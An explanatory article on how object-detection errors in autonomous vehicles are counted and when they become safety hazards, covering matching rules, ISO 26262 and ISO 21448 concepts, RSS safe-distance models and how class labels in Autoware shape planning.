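# Object-Detection Errors in Autonomous Vehicles: Which Ones Are Hazards, and How They Are Verified

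## How a vehicle detects objects, and what safety engineers call a hazard

An autonomous vehicle steers and brakes according to a list of the type, position and speed of each object around it. Neural networks produce most of that list from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). The list always contains errors. A network may place a parked van half a metre too far back, label a cyclist as a pedestrian, or report nothing where a child is standing. A perception error is any such difference between what the detector reports and what is there. Most perception errors don't change how the vehicle drives, but a few can kill someone, so testers need a way to tell them apart. The terms for doing this come from two fields that developed separately: computer vision, where researchers count errors, and automotive safety engineering, where engineers rank dangers.

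### From a sensor frame to the brakes

In a hypothetical case, the ego vehicle (the vehicle under assessment) is driving at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian 30 m ahead steps off the kerb.

The vehicle's sensors first record the scene. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical research car with six cameras that record 12 frames a second, five radars that scan 13 times a second, and one lidar that sweeps a full circle 20 times a second. Cameras capture colour and sharp edges but measure distance poorly. Lidar measures distance accurately but returns few points from distant objects. Radar measures speed directly but returns even fewer points than lidar.

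The detector turns this data into boxes. Each box has a class (pedestrian, car, traffic cone), a position, a length, width and height, a heading, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the invented case, the entry might be: pedestrian, 30.2 m ahead, 1.8 m to the right of the vehicle's path, confidence 0.81. Many detectors also estimate speed, though a single frame contains little information about it. When Caesar and colleagues gave a lidar detector one sweep, its speed estimates were off by 1.21 m/s on average. With ten sweeps, or half a second of data, the error fell to 0.30 m/s. An adult walks at about 1.4 m/s, so the one-sweep error is nearly as large as a pedestrian's speed.

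Next, the tracker links detections across frames into objects with a history and a speed. Trackers commonly keep an object for a frame or two without a detection, and wait for a second or third detection before confirming a new one. Here the tracker reports a pedestrian moving towards the road at 1.4 m/s. The predictor estimates that the pedestrian will be in the vehicle's path in about 1.3 seconds. The vehicle would reach that point in 2.2 seconds, so the planner, which chooses path and speed, selects braking at 3.5 m/s², which stops the vehicle in just under 28 m. A controller converts that deceleration into brake pressure.

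Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call the list of objects that reaches the planner the world model. They divide its uncertainty into uncertainty about an object's state (such as a speed estimate that is too low), its existence (such as a road user missing from the list), and its class. In the simplest form of this design, the planner works from the list alone, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, no later step will add her.

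### Matching, misses and phantoms

To count errors, testers compare the detector's list with a reference list, usually boxes that human annotators drew on recorded data. They first decide which reported box belongs to which real object, a step called matching. Much of what a benchmark measures depends on this step.

One common rule for deciding whether a detector has found an object uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car occupies 4 m by 2 m seen from above, and the detector reports a box of the same size 1 m too far forward. The boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. KITTI, an older driving benchmark, requires 0.7 for cars, so this car would count as missed, although it would count as found with a threshold of 0.5. The same position error lowers the IoU more for a small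 object. If a pedestrian is 0.6 m wide and the detector reports a box of the same size 0.6 m to the side, the IoU is zero.

Caesar and colleagues therefore matched by distance instead. Under the nuScenes rule, a box matches a real object of the same class if the distance between their centres on the ground is less than a threshold. The test uses thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Researchers still use this protocol, for instance in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

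After matching, a real object without a match counts as a miss (false negative), a reported object without a match counts as a phantom (false positive), and a matched pair counts as a true positive. If a car's reported centre is 2.1 m off, a 2.0 m threshold counts the car as missed and its box as a phantom. The score is the same as if the detector had failed to detect the car and reported a nonexistent one across the street. At the 4 m threshold, the box matches the car, so neither error is counted.

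In *Contour Errors*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025) scored the same tracker output on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes under two matching rules. When a match required an IoU of at least 0.5, they counted 32,103 misses and 2,499 phantoms among cars. When it required centres within 2 m, they counted 30,783 misses and 1,179 phantoms, so changing the rule alone moved 1,320 cars from missed to found. Both miss counts are high because they set the confidence cut-off at a point where the tracker finds only about half the cars. The centre-distance rule ignores heading, so a car reported at right angles to its true direction can have an error of zero. Kaul and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the reported and true boxes at the corners nearest the ego vehicle, which seems sensible, but they leave open whether this predicts safer driving.

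*Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes a case that shows why such a rule might be useful. A detector detects only the rear end of a long truck ahead. The reported box is too short and its centre is far from the truck's true centre, so the truck can count as a miss and the box as a phantom. Yet the rear end is the part the ego vehicle must not hit, and the detector located it correctly.

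The nuScenes protocol leaves out annotated objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a pedestrian whom neither sensor picked up cannot count as a miss. Hoss also notes that the nuScenes tracking evaluation uses the time when the sensors recorded the data, so computing time does not affect the result. Computing time matters on the road because a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second.

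### Wrong labels and summary scores

A wrong label occurs when the detector finds a real object but assigns it to the wrong class. According to Hoss, testers can either accept the match and record the class as wrong, or reject the match, which produces a miss for the true class and a phantom for the reported one. The nuScenes rule has the same effect as rejecting the match.

A confusion matrix keeps the cases apart. Each row stands for what was there and each column for what the detector reported. In detection it needs an extra column for misses and an extra row for phantoms. The numbers here are invented:

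| Really there | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as cyclist | Reported as car | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pedestrians | 88 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 40 cyclists | 6 | 29 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 cars | 0 | 1 | 285 | 14 |
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 12 | – |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, or true positives divided by true positives plus misses. Precision is the share of reports that were right, or true positives divided by true positives plus phantoms. Under a same-class rule, pedestrian recall in this table is 88 out of 100. Precision is 88 out of 103, or about 85%, because 15 of the reported pedestrians were cyclists or did not exist. If the testers ignore the label, recall rises to 93 out of 100, because the detector found five more pedestrians but labelled them as cyclists. Whether those five should be counted with the seven it missed entirely depends on what the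 planner does with a cyclist.

Both figures also depend on a confidence cut-off. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), for example, gives precision and recall for boxes with a score of at least 0.3 and a match within 2 m. A lower cut-off lets more boxes through, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade: testers sweep the cut-off, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. The nuScenes version discards the part where either value is below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) then averages over the set of classes C and the set of distance thresholds D:

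mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) × Σ AP(c, d), summed over every class c in C and every threshold d in D.

With ten classes and four thresholds, mAP is the mean of 40 AP values, so it can hide large differences between classes. In the 2019 results of Caesar and colleagues, the lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS had nearly equal mAPs, 30.5% and 30.4%. But PointPillars had a much higher AP for pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%) and a much lower one for bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%). Detectors have improved greatly since then, but mAP still gives every class equal weight, regardless of how the vehicle would respond to an error in that class. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes the matching measures for treating many kinds of error alike. This is the usual argument for weighting metrics by safety.

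### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers define hazards in terms of harm to people. Their main reference is ISO 26262, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) series of standards for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The online glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces the standard's definition of harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the system's malfunctioning behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

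A hazard in this sense belongs to the whole vehicle. "The vehicle does not brake for a person in its path" is a hazard; a missed detection is one possible cause of it. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains the next term with headlights. Lights that go out are a hazard, and lights that go out on a dark, winding country road are a hazardous event, because a driving situation has come in. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

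- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It refers to how often the driving situation arises, and has nothing to do with how often a part fails.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It asks whether the driver or someone else can still avert the injury.

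The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements. The official table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, for quality management, which means that ISO 26262 adds no special safety requirements. If a fault that stops a driverless car from braking for pedestrians in town is rated S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10 and the level is D. Controllability gets worse without a driver to step in, so Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to push some systems into higher levels.

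### Dangerous with nothing broken

The word "malfunctioning" in the definition of hazard makes it hard to apply to a neural network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) restricts the series to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed.

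A vehicle can fail to detect a person even when it has no fault. For example, when a person in a dark coat crosses in front of a low sun, the network might give the person a confidence of 0.24. If the cut-off is 0.3, the vehicle drives on. A diagnostic routine would find nothing wrong, because the camera is working, the chip computes every multiplication correctly, and the network is the version that the manufacturer released.

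ISO wrote a second standard for this situation, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its examples of causes include the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varied sensor input, and it adds that such factors matter particularly in systems that use machine learning. Its central term is functional insufficiency, a limit in what a system can do that leads to danger even though no part is broken. The limit can lie in the specification, if the engineers asked for too little, or in the performance, if the system falls short of what they asked for. A triggering condition is the feature of a driving scenario that makes this limit affect the system's behaviour; ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes it as "an initiator for a subsequent system reaction". In the example, the functional insufficiency is the weakness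 with dark figures against glare, the triggering condition is the low sun, and the hazardous behaviour is the failure to brake.

ISO distinguishes a badly trained network from a design fault, which ISO 26262 already covers, because the remedies differ and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe as long as the system carries it out. ISO acknowledges that a badly trained network could also be classed as a design fault.

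Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a hands-off driving feature that should switch on only on suitable roads. If perception software wrongly classes a road as suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel where they still need to steer. Under ISO 26262, they rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible. When they analysed the same feature under ISO 21448, they found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2. This is a worked example, and they assume that the remaining risk is too high, but it shows that a perception component can still be hazardous despite a QM rating.

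### Verification, validation and the trouble with "detect pedestrians"

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is enough for safety. Suppose the specification requires the detector to report every standing adult within 40 m, in daylight, in 99% of frames. Testers can verify that with a large enough set of recordings. But a vehicle driving at 100 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 64 m to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian first detected at 40 m even though the detector meets its specification.

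ISO 21448 has separate steps to verify sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system in scenarios that engineers already know. For unknown scenarios there is nothing specific to check against, so engineers have to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a limit they set beforehand.

Hoss and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Salay and Czarnecki, report that engineers cannot fully specify a perception system except by pointing to its training set. ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that they can. Without a full specification, they cannot fully verify the system, however long they test it.

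"Detect pedestrians" is too vague to test. A testable specification would have to state whether a person on a kick scooter or one climbing out of a parked car counts as a pedestrian, and how much of the body must be visible. Human annotators settle such cases one by one, and Hoss points out that even the detailed nuScenes instructions leave some properties of the boxes to their "best judgment". A specification would also need a numerical limit on gaps in tracking. Caesar and colleagues suggest that many short gaps may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds, but the right limit changes with speed and distance.

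Whether a missed detection is a hazard also depends on the rest of the vehicle. If a truck hides a cyclist, the detector cannot report her from that frame. Hoss observes that this may not matter if the planner already assumes that someone could be behind the truck. The same miss may be dangerous in a vehicle that has an identical detector but a planner that does not make this assumption.

Detection requirements are easier to write for a narrow function than for driving in general. Hoss cites SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians whose safety case (the documented argument that it is safe) includes performance requirements stated as counts of true positives, misses and phantoms. He thinks it is likely impossible to express all the conditions for safe driving on public roads as such counts in advance. He also warns against treating the counts as measures of safety, because a correctly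 matched object can still be dangerous if the system estimates its speed wrongly, and missing an object can be harmless if it is far enough away.

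## When a perception error counts as a hazard

A misclassification hazard is a perception error, or a series of them, that in some driving situation makes the vehicle behave in a way that could lead to harm. "Misclassification" here includes missed objects, phantom objects, and wrong positions and speeds, as well as wrong labels. An error can be a hazard even if nobody gets hurt, because harm only has to be possible. Whether an error is a hazard also depends on the driving situation, so an error that is hazardous on one road can be harmless on another.

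### From error to harm

A perception error injures someone only if four things happen in turn, and the chain can break at each of them:

1. The error changes the world model that the planner receives. A tracker can prevent this by keeping an object through a short gap in detections, and a radar can supply a car that the camera missed.
2. The changed world model changes what the vehicle does. If a phantom car appears in a lane that the ego vehicle isn't going to enter, the planner will probably select the same path and speed as before.
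3. The changed action creates a dangerous situation. If the detector misses a car ahead that is driving faster than the ego vehicle, the gap keeps growing anyway.
4. The dangerous situation ends in harm. Often it doesn't, because the detector finds the object late and the vehicle brakes harder, or because another driver gets out of the way.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calls a perception error safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. (MTBF is the mean time between failures.) A collision also requires what the paper calls a potentially dangerous traffic situation. When the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, for example, another car could be following too closely for its driver to react in time. The paper calls an error severe if the resulting collision could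 reach S2 or S3 on the ISO 26262 severity scale.

The driving situation can matter as much as the error itself. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assigns the same probability of perception failure, either one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, to different driving states. At high speed, failures reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections, while the reverse was true at low speed.

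It can be hard to tell whether an error has changed the vehicle's action. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) took more than 80,000 simulated scenes, removed one object at a time, as if it had been missed, and recomputed the speed and path selected by the learned planner PlanT 2.0. But the planner's output also shifted when they listed the same objects in a different order. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average, the 99th percentiles of the shifts caused by reordering. A miss that makes the vehicle drive 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) too fast would fall below the speed threshold.

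### Whether any standard defines the term

"Misclassification hazard" fits awkwardly into the vocabulary of ISO 26262, which distinguishes a hazard from its causes. The term does not appear in Hoss and colleagues' 2021 survey of the main safety standards and guidelines, which included ISO 26262, UL 4600 (a voluntary standard for autonomous products), and the forerunner of ISO 21448. They found that these documents require manufacturers to argue that the vehicle detects and responds to what matters around it, but mostly leave the design of perception tests to the manufacturers. ISO has since published ISO 21448 in full, as well as ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, so a newer document may define the term.

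Hazard analysts can also start from the vehicle's behaviour and leave the cause open. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) look for deviations from the desired behaviour in selected scenarios. They do this to avoid examining a separate set of scenarios for each of the many ways a driverless vehicle can malfunction. For example, "the vehicle turns across oncoming traffic" needs only one entry, whether the cause is a missed car, a wrong speed or a software bug. Someone still has to find out which perception errors produce the turn.

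Engineers also have to describe the driving situation. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) criticises ISO 26262 for defining "operational situation" too vaguely for automated driving. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) uses a "hazard triangle" made up of a hazardous element, an initiating mechanism and a target. Engineers try to remove or weaken at least one of the three. For a driverless car, the hazardous element might be a detector that works poorly at dusk, and the target might be a cyclist.

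### Safety-critical misses and ghosts

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a more precise definition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote it while working at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. A safety-critical miss occurs when the sensing system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one.

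"Dangerous" has a technical meaning here, which comes from their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. A situation is dangerous when the distance between two road users is less than a calculated safe distance. For one vehicle following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

d_safe = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After responding, the rear vehicle brakes at b or harder, while B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the vehicle in front.

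Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary car, with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s². The safe distance is then about 54 m. If the car is 50 m away but the detector reports it at 58 m, the error is a safety-critical miss, even though the detector found the car and labelled it correctly. Reporting the car at 50 m when it is really 58 m away is a safety-critical ghost.

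A wrong speed estimate can have the same effect. If the car ahead is moving at 10 m/s and B is 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 48 m. If the tracker estimates the car's speed as 15 m/s, the calculated safe distance drops to about 40 m. At a true gap of 45 m, the ego vehicle is too close, but according to its world model, it has no need to brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect measurement errors to cause few safety-critical misses or ghosts. They write that most of these misses come from objects the detector fails to report, and most ghosts from objects that don't exist. For comfort, their planner normally keeps a gap well above the safe distance, so a modest measurement error rarely changes whether the gap is judged safe. This seems reasonable for the distance to a car the vehicle is already following, but less so for sideways errors. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle is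 driving at 30 m/s and a stopped vehicle is 150 m ahead. The ego vehicle has to start braking at 3 m/s² or more if the stopped vehicle is in its lane, but needs no strong braking if the stopped vehicle is at the roadside. The two positions are 5 m apart, less than 3.5% of the distance. They discuss this example under comfort, and there may still be time to correct an error that places an in-lane vehicle at the roadside. If the error persists until the gap is too short, it becomes a safety-critical miss.

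Oboril and colleagues write the test for a miss in car-following as an inequality:

d_perceived > d_safe > d_real.

Treating an undetected object as infinitely far away lets the same test cover missed cars and misplaced ones. An error matters for safety only if it puts the car's perceived position on the wrong side of the safe distance, whether a matching rule counts the misplaced car as found or as a miss plus a false detection.

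A weakness of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' definitions is that they judge one moment at a time. When discussing comfort, the same researchers observe that failing to detect a slower car 100 m ahead for a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference to the ride. As of 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no one who had extended the definitions of the safety-critical miss and ghost to several time steps, or demonstrated them on real data.

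### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define hazards over sequences of frames. They build up the definition in four steps.

A perception task T assigns the correct output T(x) to every sensor input x. A misperception is a frame (x, y) whose output y differs from T(x). This includes every error, even a box that is off by one centimetre, so a misperception may or may not be dangerous.

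A frame misperception pattern defines a kind of error by giving, for each correct output, the set of wrong outputs of that kind. For example, FN₂₀ covers every output that leaves out an object within 20 m of the ego vehicle. If there is no object within 20 m, the set is empty because the detector can't make this error in that frame. A misperception pattern describes errors across a whole drive, represented as a finite sequence of states, one per frame. "FN₂₀ in at least 30% of the frames" is such a pattern.

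The hazardous-behaviour-sensitive scenario (HBSS) describes the driving situation. It is a set of drives with a particular combination of operational scenario and reactions by other road users, in which the ego vehicle could behave hazardously. Every drive in the set would end in a crash if the ego vehicle behaved in that hazardous way. The definition does not include perception.

A hazardous misperception pattern is the pair ⟨HBSS, MP⟩, where MP specifies the sequences of misperceptions that cause the hazardous behaviour in that scenario. A drive d satisfies it if

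HBSS(d) ∧ ∃d′ (MP(d′) ∧ d′ ⊆ d),

that is, if the scenario occurs over the whole drive and some part of the drive contains one of those sequences.

In their example, the ego vehicle is waiting at an intersection to turn left across oncoming traffic. The hazardous behaviour is to begin the turn when an oncoming car is too close, and the other driver can't stop in time. The MP half contains the sequences of errors that make the road appear clear. The detector might miss the oncoming car for several frames, or it might repeatedly misplace the car so that the tracker calculates too low a speed. Engineers would have to find the exact sequences by analysis and experiment. The faster the oncoming car, the fewer misses it may take to cause a severe crash. The example also shows a limit of Oboril and colleagues' definition, which refers to emergency manoeuvres and suits the motorway driving they studied.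 Here the error makes the vehicle start an ordinary manoeuvre at the wrong time.

Whether a perception error is a hazard therefore depends on the sequence of errors and the situation in which they occur. A single frame in which the oncoming car is missing looks the same whether the car reappears in the next frame or stays missing for two seconds, and whether the ego vehicle is about to turn or is parked. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which describes tests with deliberately inserted perception errors, reports that an error's persistence, as well as its probability, significantly changed its effect on safety.

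Researchers don't always keep to this. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes a stopped-car scenario from Salay and colleagues, in which only a long run of misses causes a crash, but labels any single miss inside a region of interest as a hazardous misperception. This may be a sensible simplification for a monitor that is supposed to raise an alarm early, but using it to count hazards would give a number that is far too high.

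In practice, Salay and colleagues also allow engineers to define MP too broadly, so that it includes some harmless sequences, because this makes the vehicle look less safe than it is. If they define it too narrowly, they could overlook a crash.

### Five hard cases

The definitions mostly agree that missing a car straight ahead is a hazard. They differ more on errors that seem harmless and on errors whose harm depends on somebody else.

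If the ego vehicle keeps its lane and speed, missing a car behind it usually changes nothing, and under RSS the rear driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The miss becomes dangerous when the ego vehicle is about to change lanes or reverse. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, 2023) uses a more cautious test, in which an object is irrelevant only if it does not limit the set of safe actions available to the ego vehicle, with all uncertainties taken into account. Under that test, a car close behind in the next lane is relevant even if the ego vehicle never changes lanes, because a lane change would be unsafe. This test helps decide which objects to include in an evaluation, but it doesn't show that missing one of them caused any danger.

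**Labelling a van as a truck** has no effect on the driving if the planner treats the two alike. But it can matter if the planner expects trucks to brake at no more than 6 m/s² and vans at up to 8 m/s². With both vehicles at 20 m/s and the earlier values for everything else, the safe distance is then about 29 m behind a van and 21 m behind a truck. A vehicle that follows a mislabelled van at 25 m is too close, even though the position, size and speed in its world model are correct. Hoss and colleagues describe a similar condition from earlier work by Salay's group, in which labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist raises the possible severity if the vehicle drives less cautiously around cyclists.

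For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whether missing a pedestrian on the pavement is safety-critical depends on the type of road. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so the vehicle has to be careful around them from the start. On a road where cars have priority, the vehicle may assume that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so missing her is not safety-critical until she steps into the road. If she steps out at a safe distance, the vehicle must brake. If she steps out closer than that and the vehicle hits her, they hold that the vehicle is not responsible.

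The earlier misses can still cause harm by delaying the tracker. Suppose the detector first finds the pedestrian as she leaves the kerb. A tracker that needs three detections at ten frames a second will confirm her 0.2 s later, and a vehicle at 50 km/h covers nearly 3 m in that time. If the tracker had been following her on the pavement, it could have reported her movement sooner. A frame-by-frame test would count the misses on the pavement as harmless, but Salay and colleagues' definition can include them in the hazardous sequence. That seems right, because they helped cause the delay.

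A tracker can bridge a missed detection. In Salay and colleagues' example system, the tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. If the detector misses a car for eight frames, or 0.8 s, the car stays in the world model, and the planner may behave exactly as it would have without the error. But the tracker has to predict where the car is during the gap. If the car starts braking at 5 m/s² when the gap begins, and the tracker assumes a constant speed, its speed estimate will be 4 m/s too high by the end. The safety test then applies to this speed error rather than the miss itself.

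**An error can be a hazard even when another driver's reaction prevents a crash.** In the left-turn case, suppose the oncoming driver brakes hard and stops in time. The ego vehicle has still made the same errors and the same bad turn as in the drive that ended in a crash. Salay and colleagues include the other driver's reaction in the scenario, so strictly this drive falls outside the HBSS. ISO 26262 handles the case more naturally, because the other driver's reaction affects only the controllability rating and doesn't remove the hazard. The run of errors was a misclassification hazard because it could have led to harm, and a test that counts only crashes would miss it.

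### Whether a harmless error is a failure at all

If most errors are harmless, it may be wrong to call them failures. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues for this. He was responsible for automated-vehicle standards at Mobileye and worked at Intel, its parent company at the time. His argument has four premises:

1. A sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident, such as a crash.
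2. Driving safely means complying with a safety model. He uses RSS, whose rules include keeping a safe distance, taking care where visibility is limited, and avoiding a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.
3. If the vehicle perceives all other road users accurately, nothing else in it fails, and the others stay within reasonable and foreseeable limits, there should be no accidents.
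4. Under those conditions, only a sensing failure could lead to an accident, and it could do so only by making the vehicle break the rules of the model. Weast doesn't spell out the second half of this, but his conclusion needs it.

He concludes that a sensing failure should not count as a failure if the vehicle still complies with the safety model. His clearest example is an object 50 m off the side of the road. The model requires the same driving whether or not the sensors detect it. He also asks whether failing to identify an object in one frame out of 60 should count as a failure. He suggests that when an object's label keeps changing, the vehicle can use worst-case values that are safe for every label.

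The example of the roadside object is convincing, but the example of the 59 frames is less so, because the success rate doesn't reflect whether the misses are consecutive. At ten frames a second, a detector that finds an object in 59 of every 60 frames misses it in ten frames per minute. A tracker like the one in Salay and colleagues' example will keep the object if those misses are spread out, but drop it if they come in a row.

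The third premise depends on how other people drive. Weast writes that phantoms may make the ride uncomfortable but won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that many drivers don't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS, warn that a phantom can be dangerous when the vehicle brakes hard at high speed with a car behind it. The following driver may be to blame for the crash, but someone can still be injured, and ISO 26262 defines harm by the injury. So a vehicle can comply with RSS and still have a misclassification hazard.

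Another objection is that the argument assumes a correct safety model. In the earlier example at 20 m/s, suppose a stationary car is 60 m away but the detector reports it at 70 m. If the ego vehicle can count on braking at 5 m/s², the safe distance is 54 m, so both positions are safe and Weast would not call the error a failure. On a wet road where it can only count on 4 m/s², the safe distance is 65 m and the same error is a safety-critical miss. Weast replies that every useful vehicle has to make assumptions. A vehicle that always assumed the car ahead could brake like a race car would leave enormous gaps and disrupt traffic. He wants the assumed values to be open to inspection and adjusted to what each society expects. This is a fair defence of using a model, but it also means that an error can become a failure because a regulator changes a value, so testers need to keep records of errors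 that don't count as failures under the current values.

Relevance also depends on the planner. Hoss and colleagues point out that if testers measure relevance by running the actual driving software, they must repeat the work after even a minor update to that software. The usual solution is to replace the planner with a formal description of safe behaviour. Hoss and colleagues describe a proposal by Salay's group in which testers use RSS to compute the set of safe actions twice, once from the world model and once from the reference data. The perception error is a potential safety risk if the first set includes an action that the second does not. Testers can then change the planner without repeating the comparison.

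This works only if every planner they use follows the model. That is a large assumption for a learned planner such as PlanT 2.0, whose planned speed can change with the order of its input. Weast proposes running RSS inside the vehicle as a check on such software, which would help if the check receives correct data. Testing with the actual planner can misjudge relevance. If the planner does not respond to a child it should brake for, removing the child from the list changes nothing, so the test that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use would rate the child as irrelevant.

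Weast's rule is reasonable for deciding which errors to include in a rate of dangerous failures, provided that the safety model and the planner stay fixed, but it is a poor rule for deciding which errors to investigate. Salay and colleagues also leave harmless misperceptions out of their safety argument, but they note that errors can be linked. For example, a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. Missing an oddly shaped trailer for a single frame is harmless when the trailer is parked well off the road, but that error may be the only warning before the vehicle meets the same trailer in its own lane.

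## Wrong labels: which confusions between classes change the driving

A wrong label can change the driving only if later software uses the class. The harm it can do therefore depends on the rules the vehicle's programmers attached to each class. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because its public documentation describes many of these rules.

### How a label reaches the steering and brakes

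Prediction software uses an object's label to predict how it is likely to move. Autoware Foundation's *map_based_prediction* requires the label as an input. One prediction package on ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, generates lane-following paths for vehicles, constant-velocity paths for pedestrians and a mixture of the two for cyclists. Labelling a car as a truck is harmless in this package because both get the vehicle model. Labelling a pedestrian at the kerb as a post is dangerous because software that treats posts as stationary won't predict a step into the road. Labelling a post as a pedestrian makes the vehicle slow down for an object that can't move.

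Confusing two moving classes can also be dangerous. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, built a predictor called HAICU that takes class probabilities as input. When they labeled every object in a scene "pedestrian" with full certainty, HAICU predicted that the cars would move forward at walking speed. If the same thing happened to a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, the predictor would expect her to travel about 4 m in three seconds, at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, when she would actually travel 15 m. A vehicle that relied on that prediction to turn across her path could hit her.

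The label can also affect how much room the vehicle leaves when passing an object. Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* describes software that steers around stopped objects, keeping a sideways margin that developers set for each class. The sample settings for a car are a minimum of 0.2 m, or 0.7 m if it is parked and a door might open, plus up to 0.3 m where there is room. Mistaking a truck for a car is harmless if both have the same settings. But suppose developers require 1.5 m for bicycles (an invented value). A vehicle that mistakes a stationary cyclist for a parked car could then pass the cyclist at 0.7 m. If it mistakes a parked car for a cyclist, it leaves 0.8 m more than it needs, or waits behind the car if the road is too narrow.

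Right-of-way rules also depend on the label. The same Autoware module never steers around a pedestrian or bicycle within 2 m of a crosswalk, because the vehicle should stop and let them cross. It may steer around a car, truck, bus or trailer after other checks, such as how long the object has stood still. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist is harmless under this rule. The rule does not protect a pedestrian labelled as a car, although another part of the software may still stop the vehicle. If a parked car near a crosswalk is labelled as a pedestrian, the vehicle could keep waiting for it to cross.

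Finally, the label can determine whether the vehicle stops for an object or drives over it. According to ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*, Autoware's stopping software considers only the object types selected in its settings. Autoware Foundation's *autoware obstacle cruise planner* lists an on/off switch for each type, including unknown objects. Autoware Foundation's *label based euclidean cluster* describes an earlier processing step that groups labelled sensor points into objects and discards every point whose class the developers have mapped to "ignore". If they map plastic bags to "ignore", labelling a heap of leaves as a bag is harmless, but labelling a concrete block or a person lying in the road as a bag has the same effect as failing to detect them. Labelling a bag as a block makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

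### Labels that keep changing

A detector may also label the same object differently from one frame to the next. In a large dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most probable class changed for 2.1% of objects while the vehicle was observing them. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a named class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one named class to another. In one scene, a nearby car was relabeled as a pedestrian in the middle of an intersection. In another, a pedestrian waiting to cross right beside the ego vehicle was relabeled as a car.

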